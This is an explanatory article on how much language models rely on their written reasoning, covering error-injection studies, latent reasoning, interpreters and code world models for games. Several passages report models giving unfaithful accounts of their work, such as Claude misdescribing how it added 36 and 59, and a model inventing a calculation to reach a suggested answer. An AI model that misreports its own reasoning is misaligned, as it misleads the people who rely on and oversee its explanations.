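Gemma and Llama followed more errors on the sets where they were less accurate. This doesn't show that difficulty is the cause, because the sets also had different kinds of errors. In the main experiment, only GSM8K had changed numbers and operations, while the other two sets had misleading text. Two comparisons avoid this problem. With the same five kinds of misleading text, Gemma followed errors 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. Within MMLU, where every question has four choices, the rate of following errors ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for the global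 facts subject.

Jia and Mu also tried both types of change on an easy and a hard set of arithmetic problems:

| Gemma followed the error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| After a changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| After misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, including these extra ones. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the statistical model explained, the type of change for 0.8 per cent, and their interaction for 0.4 per cent. In this model, they ranked difficulty by set of questions, so other differences between the sets could contribute to the 98.8 per cent.

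The type of change can still matter a lot for a particular task. In multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed changed numbers 46 points more often than misleading text, but on logic and counting tasks it followed them slightly less often. Jia and Mu's explanation is that changing a number disrupts the reasoning only when the task is a calculation.

The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding one to a number had nearly the same effect as doubling it. Continuations followed early errors 33.5 per cent of the time and late errors 22.5 per cent of the time. One reason is that more of the remaining steps can depend on an early mistake.

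The scoring somewhat exaggerates the difference between easy and hard questions. Two people checked 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. In a random part of this sample, they found that Gemma followed the error in none of the GSM8K cases, 15 per cent of the MMLU cases and 24 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The original labels had put the BIG-Bench Hard figure at 44 per cent. Many of the mislabelled answers were words or letters that the scoring program had failed to recognise as correct. The order of the three sets stays the same, and the comparison within MMLU doesn't depend on the BIG-Bench Hard labels. The distinction between ignoring and correcting an error is much less reliable, because it depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the continuations.

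Accuracy doesn't fully determine how much a model relies on its text. Llama was about as accurate on GSM8K as Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard, but it followed errors much less often. The small DeepSeek model followed few errors on any set. It followed fewer on MMLU than on GSM8K, but the order of the sets is less reliable for this model because only 1,603 of its continuations met the conditions for inclusion. Its training on long reasoning may have taught it to check what it has written. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained their model on examples with wrong states.

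The ball example suggests why difficulty matters. Suppose the text gives ACBDE instead of CABDE after two swaps. If the prompt still contains the starting order and the swaps, the model may be able to combine the two swaps in one pass and ignore the wrong line. After 50 swaps, working out the right order from the list of swaps is much harder, so the written order matters more.

A model that ignores one wrong line may also still need the written reasoning, because it may redo that step correctly in the text it writes next. Jia and Mu measured how much the model relies on a single altered step. Removing all the reasoning tests whether it needs any written steps.

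### Which parts of a long solution help

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how much each part of a solution contributes without putting in mistakes. They stopped a model's solution at some point, let the model finish it 128 times and counted the correct answers. The **potential** of the partial text c for question x is

pot(c; x) = P(the final answer is correct, given x and c)

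If a few tokens raise the model's chance of answering correctly from 0.1 to 0.8, they probably contain a step that the model usually fails at. Tokens that leave this chance unchanged can still contain necessary work, such as a multiplication that the model always gets right.

On difficult competition problems, the potential often rose sharply within a few tokens, and it fell sharply when a model started an approach that failed. In some correct solutions, it stayed near zero until the end, usually because the model was guessing. This happened in 20 per cent of the solutions from the smallest model without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in none from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

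The content of a good step can also help a different model. As little as the first 20 per cent of a stronger model's solution allowed weaker models to solve problems they had previously failed. One such useful step is the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

With this identity, the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1, or 869. Extra computation can't explain why a particular line like this helps so much. But because the identity isn't a state of a changing situation, the finding supports a broader version of the stored states explanation, in which the text can hold any result the model needs later.

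### A wrong account with useful results

A model can depend on the numbers it writes even if it describes its method incorrectly. Claude, for example, wrongly said that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: its steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The explanation doesn't have to list every internal operation.

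Claude's account of the addition is incomplete, but the written sum could still matter. If the model has to add 36 and 59 and then use the total in a long calculation, later steps may need the written 95, however the model got it. Similarly, a model might write that it swaps the first and third balls while its neurons look up the result, CBADE, in a transition table. That account would be wrong, but the next swap would still start from CBADE.

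A model can learn to describe addition from people's explanations, while training on correct sums can produce a different internal method. Ordinary next-token training doesn't require the description to match that method.

Some written results are unnecessary too. Barez and colleagues describe a solution in which a model gives the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the mistake, so it must have obtained 13 in some other way. In another case, a prompt suggested 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem, and the model worked backwards to invent a calculation ending in 4.

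A model is more likely to need its written reasoning on a harder problem. If the answer takes more dependent steps than fit into one forward pass, and the model has no stored answer or shortcut, it has to carry some intermediate results through the text. The text is then part of the computation, even if it explains the computation badly.

### Reasoning without words

Words are one way to send an intermediate result back to the first layer, but a network can also send back the activations themselves. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this. Instead of choosing a token after each pass, it uses the network's final vector as the next input:

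h(k+1) = T(x, h(k))

Here x is the question, h(k) is what the model has computed after k rounds, and T is one pass through the transformer. In the ball example, h(2) could represent CABDE without the model writing those letters. A vector can also represent several possibilities at once. But the model never has to choose an exact symbol, and Nye and colleagues expected that choosing exact symbols would keep small errors from growing.

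A **looped transformer** runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. Geiping and colleagues' 2025 recurrent-depth model is an example. Every round uses the same parameters, so a transition rule learned for one round is available in the next. The extra rounds add serial computation that doesn't appear in the text, so the model can do more between written tokens than a single pass through its layers would allow.

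In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compared latent models with written steps. They represented a computation as a graph whose points are operations and whose arrows show which results each operation needs. A chain of thought can carry out the operations one at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the size of the graph. A latent model can instead carry out all the operations at one level in the same round, so the number of rounds grows with the graph's depth.

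Combining 1,024 swaps in pairs would therefore take about 1,023 written steps but only ten latent rounds, ignoring constant factors. Applying the swaps one by one gives a graph whose depth equals its size, so latent reasoning has no such advantage. Even when latent reasoning takes fewer rounds, the model's vectors have to be large enough to hold many results at once, and each round of a looped transformer recomputes every position in the text.

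Written steps have an advantage in estimating how many solutions a problem has when counting them exactly would take too long. A model that picks tokens at random can generate many samples and estimate the number from them. Xu and Sato prove that this works for some problems where a latent model without randomness can't count the solutions exactly. The advantage comes from random choice rather than from words, so written steps may have no advantage over a latent model that also makes random choices.

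A model can also mix the two. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a looped transformer that carries out L steps of a simulated machine for every token it writes. With ten rounds per token, a model tracking the balls could do the same serial work while writing only every tenth order, so the text would be a tenth as long. The construction assumes that the model's memory already contains the right starting values, and nobody has yet trained such a model. Zhou and Lu suspect that training would be difficult because the text doesn't show the steps in between.

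### Whether latent models go through the steps

A model whose design allows step-by-step computation may not learn to do it. Liang and Pan examined this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026), using CODI, a method that trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode, the network writes out each step. In student mode, it produces six vectors instead, and training pushes its activations just before the answer towards the teacher's.

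They trained a three-layer network on calculations of the form

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50

with s(1) equal to the first input. For the inputs 7, 10 and 3, the network has to turn 7 into 21, because 7 × 10 + 1 = 71, and then 21 into 14. With two such steps, the researchers could read the intermediate value from the six vectors. Patching showed that the answer depended on that value, mainly at the start of the latent reasoning. The last input took a separate route straight to the answer position, where the network combined it with the intermediate value.

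With three steps, both intermediate values appeared. With four or more, the researchers could reliably find only the last one or two. The student therefore didn't reproduce the full sequence of states, even though its teacher had written out every one.

The task's arithmetic helps explain this. Multiplying by 10, taking the remainder after division by 50 and adding 1 turns both 7 and 12 into 21, so which of the two the network started with no longer affects the answer. Thirty of the 50 possible multipliers merge some values in this way, so after several steps the answer depends little on the early inputs, and the network can rely mostly on the later ones.

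When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, only multiplication by zero merged different values, so the answer usually depended on the whole history. The network became less accurate and did not work through every step. Its intermediate values became harder to find or disappeared. A second task, in which the researchers controlled how many steps merged different states, showed the same pattern.

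Swapping balls resembles the prime case, because a swap never turns two different orders into the same one. A latent model trained like this one could not safely forget any early swaps, and might have trouble with long lists. But the network had only three layers and six latent vectors, so a larger model with more rounds might learn to follow every swap.

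## Handing the simulation to code and other tools

A model that writes out every state still has to work out each step itself, and it can get any of them wrong. A **tool call** lets it pass those steps to another system. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a short program or a search query. The software running the model recognises the request, pauses the writing and sends the request to the tool. It then adds the tool's output to the text, and the model continues from there as it would from its own writing.

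The most useful tool for simulation is usually an interpreter, software that runs a program line by line. For the five balls, the model could write a loop that goes through the list of swaps and exchanges two entries each time. The code for this loop is equally short for four swaps and for a million.

### A ball that bounces fourteen times

Suppose someone drops a ball from 2 metres, and after each bounce it rises to 80 per cent of its previous height. At which bounce does it first rise less than 10 centimetres? The state is the latest height, and the transition rule is

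h(n+1) = 0.8 × h(n), with h(0) = 200 cm

The ball loses less height with each bounce and still rises 65.5 centimetres after the fifth. A model that answers immediately may rely on a rule of thumb instead, multiplying the 40 centimetres lost on the first bounce by five and concluding that the ball has lost all 200 centimetres of its original height.

A model that writes out the heights needs fourteen lines: 160, 128, 102.4, 81.9, 65.5, 52.4, 41.9, 33.6, 26.8, 21.5, 17.2, 13.7, 11.0 and 8.8 centimetres. The answer is the 14th bounce. The model could also write this program:

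```
height = 200
bounces = 0
while height >= 10:
    height = height * 0.8
    bounces = bounces + 1
print(bounces)
```

The interpreter goes through the same fourteen heights and returns 14. If the question were about 1 millimetre, the answer would be the 35th bounce. The written version would need 35 lines, but the program would need only one changed number.

Written reasoning can tolerate a small mistake in this example. An error of 5 centimetres on the third line shrinks to less than half a centimetre by the fourteenth, so the answer would still be right. With the swapped balls, later steps don't correct a wrong order, so exact execution matters much more. The bouncing ball problem can also be solved with a formula, which shows that n has to be greater than ln 0.05 / ln 0.8, or about 13.4. The loop is more flexible because it would still work if the ball hit a different surface each time.

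### Programs that run perfectly and are wrong

Running the simulation in an interpreter takes little compute and is exact apart from tiny rounding errors in decimals. The model can still choose the wrong state variables or transition rule or make an error in the code before execution, and it can misread the result afterward.

Physics textbooks usually describe a bounce by the share of its *speed* that the ball keeps. Height depends on the square of the speed, so a ball that keeps 80 per cent of its speed rises to only 64 per cent of its previous height. A model that follows this convention might multiply by 0.64 instead of 0.8, even though the ball in the question keeps 80 per cent of its height. The program then runs without an error message and prints 7, which is the correct answer for a different ball. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out that running the program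 doesn't catch such errors, because an interpreter executes the code as written, whether or not it fits the problem.

A missing state variable is just as hard to notice. Suppose the ball rolls onto a carpet after the fifth bounce and from then on keeps only half its height at each bounce. It then rises less than 10 centimetres at the eighth bounce, but a program with no variable for the surface still prints 14.

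Mistakes in the code itself are sometimes easier to find. If the model misspells a command, the interpreter returns an error message, and the model can try again. But a loop that starts counting at 1 runs normally and prints 15. The model could also print the final height, 8.8, and mistake it for the number of bounces.

### From word problems to physics engines

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested how much an interpreter helps a model that already reasons in writing. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few example questions, each with a Python program as its solution. The examples left out the final answers, so the model wrote only a program, which an interpreter then ran. The table compares this method with the same model answering immediately or writing a chain of thought.

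| Codex, per cent correct | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (the same problems with larger numbers) | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Questions about a changing table of penguins | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

The researchers made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. They then compared the chains of thought for the original and altered versions of a problem in 25 cases. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model mostly had the right plan and got the arithmetic wrong. The programs also did worse on GSM-Hard. Since an interpreter handles large numbers as easily as small ones, that loss must come from the programs the model wrote or from the altered questions.

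On GSM8K, programs had a smaller advantage over chain of thought when the model attempted each problem 40 times and its most common answer was used. Programs then scored 80.4 per cent and chain of thought 78.0. Voting removes many slips, and much of the interpreter's benefit on problems with small numbers seems to come from preventing them.

The model still has to supply knowledge that the interpreter lacks. In the counting task, one question lists furniture, fridges and vegetables and asks for the number of vegetables. The program adds up the quantities, but the model has to leave out the fridges and classify a cabbage as a vegetable.

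A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move, using general laws of motion already built into it. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used one in a system called Mind's Eye. According to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), Mind's Eye gives a language model the outcome of a physics simulation to improve its answers to physics questions.

Interpreting that outcome can be a separate task. An engine might report the height of the bouncing ball a thousand times per second, while the question is only about the top of each bounce. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* builds on earlier evidence that language models reason better about events than about such raw records, so it adds code that finds patterns in the record. For the ball, these patterns could be the bounces and their heights.

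Other questions contain steps that no interpreter can run. To count a restaurant's sarcastic reviews, for example, a program has to recognise sarcasm, and Python has no command for that. Chain of Code, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the model write the whole program anyway. As the program runs, the interpreter executes the lines it can, and the model predicts what the others would return.

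### Writing down the rules of a game

A program can also hold the rules of a whole world, so that an agent can try out many actions in it. Researchers call such a program a **code world model**. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the reasons for using code: it runs fast, its syntax is exact, and people can read it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions a game needs. One is the transition rule, which takes a state and a move and returns the next state. Others return the legal moves, the player whose turn it is, the payoffs, and what each player can see.

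In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten games. They invented four of the games so that no code for them could be in the training data. For each game, Gemini received the rules in English and records of five playthroughs. Each recorded move tested whether the program predicted the right next state, legal moves and rewards. When a test failed, Gemini received the error and revised the program, up to 500 times.

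A search algorithm called **Monte Carlo tree search** then used the program to choose moves. It tries moves in the simulated game and estimates how good the resulting positions are, often by playing random moves until the game ends. It spends more trials on moves that have done well. Here it ran 1,000 simulations before each move. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which reasoned about each position and chose a move directly. The table shows the results of 200 games of each kind in which both players could see everything.

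| Game | Program and search won | Drawn | Gemini won | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |

A player who failed to give a valid move in time forfeited the game, and neither player could ask which moves were legal. Every backgammon win was by forfeit, so those games show that Gemini couldn't reliably produce legal moves, not that it planned badly. Connect Four is better evidence about planning, because Gemini followed the rules in 197 of the games it lost.

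The winning side had both exact rules and a search, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Lehrach and colleagues also trained a small network inside the same programs to choose moves without searching. At Connect Four, this network beat Gemini in 92 of 100 games when it moved first but in only 2 of 100 when it moved second. The search therefore accounts for much of the advantage in that game. The rules were as good as the originals, since the agent won 97 of 200 Connect Four games against an opponent that searched with the game's true code.

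Gin rummy was the clearest failure. Its scoring has several stages, and after 500 calls to Gemini the program still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong. In Hand of War, one of the invented card games, the program got about 98 per cent of transitions right, yet the agent lost more often than it won. When the agent moved second, 39 of its 62 losses were forfeits.

### A rule that the tests never reach

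A program that passes every test can still be wrong in cases that matter. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, gave models from the GPT-5.4 family the description of a small board game but left out the rule that the player with more material wins if the game reaches the maximum number of moves. This rule decided only 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones.

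A program without the rule could pass all its tests if none of the sampled random games happened to involve it. It was right about at least 98 per cent of the states that the search visited. To measure the cost, Aguilar Martín used a hand-built agent that played like the incomplete program. It scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both sides had the true rules. The expected harm from such an omission is

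harm = cost in play × (1 − r)^N

where r is the chance that a random game involves the missing rule and N is the number of games in the test. With r = 0.025, five random games miss the rule 88 per cent of the time, and a hundred miss it 8 per cent of the time. Lehrach and colleagues used five games but also gave Gemini the full rules, so their programs didn't depend on the sample alone.

Giving the models more examples didn't fix the program. They didn't infer the missing rule even when the data included cases where it applied. Adding the rule to the description worked better. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate given rules into code but don't infer new ones, at least in the conditions he tried.

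Better tests can at least reveal the problem. In another game, a function that inferred hidden information passed 2,000 random test games, but the agent that used it lost every match. Replacing one of those test games with one played by a trusted search program exposed the error. Tests should therefore include situations that a good player reaches, not just random ones.

### The same model in text and in code

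The rules of a video game are often hidden, unlike the exact written rules of a board game. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write simulators for four Atari games from records of play that listed objects and their positions instead of pixels. The researchers selected the most informative moments, such as collisions, and added a file describing the objects, controls and scene layout.

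They then used the simulator to show Qwen3-Coder the result of each possible action, and the model chose one. For comparison, Qwen3-Coder also predicted the results directly in text. A prediction covered 8 frames of the game, or 16 in Skiing, and counted as correct only if it gave the player's exact final position. In a third version, the results came from the real game, so they were always right.

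| Game | Correct for the chosen action, text | Correct for the chosen action, program | Score with text / program / real previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 3% | 95% | 63 / 84 / 21 |
| Alien | 0% | 50% | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2% | 49% | 5 of 8 goals / 5 of 8 / 5 of 8 |
| Skiing | 0% | 9% | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The program predicted positions much better in three of the games, but this hardly affected the scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, perfect previews didn't get Qwen3-Coder past the fifth goal either, so something other than the predictions held it back. The scores in Assault are too erratic to interpret, since the model did worst with perfect previews. Each score comes from a separate run.

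The percentages also depend on which situations came up during play. When Dong and colleagues tested both methods on the same set of random situations, the program was right 98 per cent of the time in Assault, and the text predictions were never right. In Skiing, the program was right 69 per cent of the time and the text predictions 31 per cent. But the program was only slightly ahead in Montezuma's Revenge, with 16 per cent against 12, and the two methods did equally well in Alien.

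Some of the text model's successes required no simulation. During play in Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted the player's position correctly 99 per cent of the time when the player did nothing, but never when the player moved left or right. The program was correct about 48 per cent of the time for each of those moves. But it always gave the same result for the same situation, so it couldn't represent enemies that move at random, and an action that looked safe in the preview could still fail.

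### Training a model to imitate the interpreter

Meta instead trained a language model to do the interpreter's work. *CWM* (2025) describes this 32-billion-parameter model, called Code World Model. Here "world model" refers to the neural network that predicts what code will do, not to a program written by a network.

Its training data included recordings of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. Each recording alternates between the values of the variables and the next line of code. For the bouncing ball, it would show a height of 200 and zero bounces, then the line that multiplies the height by 0.8, then a height of 160. An ellipsis stands for every variable that hasn't changed. Nye and colleagues had trained a model on similar recordings in 2021, but of far fewer programs.

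Meta measured the effect of the traces by training smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised their accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, but their success rate at fixing bugs in real software stayed at about 18 per cent. That rate rose to 22 per cent only after Meta added records of agents working on software. Simulating a program line by line and repairing one seem to be largely separate skills, at least in models of this size.

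The full-size model could predict a function's output in several ways:

| Method | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Give the output immediately, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Give the output immediately, in an ordinary answer | 66.6% |
| Write the full trace | 87.7% |
| Reason in words | 94.3% |

Reasoning in words was the most accurate method but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. Before the model's final stage of reinforcement learning, traces were more accurate than reasoning in words, at 87.3 per cent against 83.3 per cent. That stage rewarded reasoning in words and barely changed the accuracy of traces.

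For functions this short, a real interpreter is better than any of these methods. A model that can imitate one is useful when the code won't run, for example because part of it is missing. It may also answer some questions that running the code can't settle, such as whether a program that is still running after an hour will ever stop. Meta tested this on 230 small programs, half of which never stop, and CWM was right about 94 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did equally well without Meta's training recipe, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on it.

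### When a model doesn't call the tool

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that the model would use a tool. Gao and colleagues prompted Codex with examples that were all solved by programs, so it wrote a program every time. The game-playing systems always ran a search. The results show what a tool adds when a model uses it, but not how often a model would choose to use one.

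A chatbot usually has to make that choice itself. It does so the same way it chooses any other word, so at some point in the text, starting a tool call has to be more probable than starting an answer. This is least likely when the model can easily produce a wrong answer. In the bouncing-ball question, nothing obvious would prompt a model that has already arrived at five bounces to write a program.

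The model also has to judge how reliable its work would be. It might write out fourteen heights without a mistake but make one somewhere in fourteen hundred, even though both tasks begin with the same easy multiplication. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a model can be wrong about its own methods, so it could also be wrong about when it needs help.

Some questions require a calculation without making that obvious. A story about a shop may mention deliveries and sales with no instruction to keep a running total, and a model may answer from the gist of the story instead of calculating.

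Training can help models learn to call a tool, but only if it includes questions that the tool helps them answer. If a model gets nearly all its practice questions right without a tool, calling one earns no extra reward. Having the tool available isn't enough, and the survey by Li and colleagues includes agents that had a simulator but hardly ever consulted it.

### Whose simulation it is

When a language model writes a program to find the 14th bounce, it's debatable whether the language model has a world model of the ball. Li and colleagues count the language model as the world model only if it predicts the next state itself. If it writes a program to do that, the world model is the code together with the system that runs it, and the language model is only the program's author.

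The kind of intervention researchers use on networks supports this answer. If someone changed the height in the interpreter's memory from 65.5 to 30 centimetres after the fifth bounce, the final count would fall from 14 to 10. No similar change is possible inside the language model, because it isn't running while the interpreter simulates the bounces. The model never has to represent a height of 65.5 centimetres, and if someone later asked about the fifth bounce, it would have to work out the height or call the tool again.

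The argument for crediting the model is that it chose height as the state, wrote the rule and set the condition for stopping the loop. The interpreter contains nothing about balls, and would multiply by 0.64 or 0.8, whichever the model wrote. Similarly, an engineer can understand a bridge even if a computer calculates the loads.

How much credit the model deserves depends on where the rule came from. In the bouncing-ball question, the prompt gives the rule, and the model only has to translate it into code. To calculate how long a dropped ball takes to reach the floor, the model would have to supply the effect of gravity itself. For a familiar exercise such as the Tower of Hanoi, it might produce the simulator by lookup, retrieving the whole program from memory.

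In the game experiments, people supplied a good part of the rules. Aguilar Martín's models didn't recover the rule he had left out. In Montezuma's Revenge, Dong and colleagues removed the file describing the game and had models write the program from the records alone. The accuracy of Qwen3-Coder's program at predicting single frames fell from 46 to 24 per cent, while that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program fell only from 31 to 30 per cent, so models differ in how much they depend on such help.

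If simulation means holding a state and applying a rule to it repeatedly, only the combined system simulates the ball. The model may still have a world model in the looser sense, since it can state a rule that answers questions about the ball. A model can also carry out a simulation itself and use a tool to check it. In one of Meta's examples, CWM wrote a solution to a programming problem, predicted what it would print for several inputs, then ran it and compared the results.
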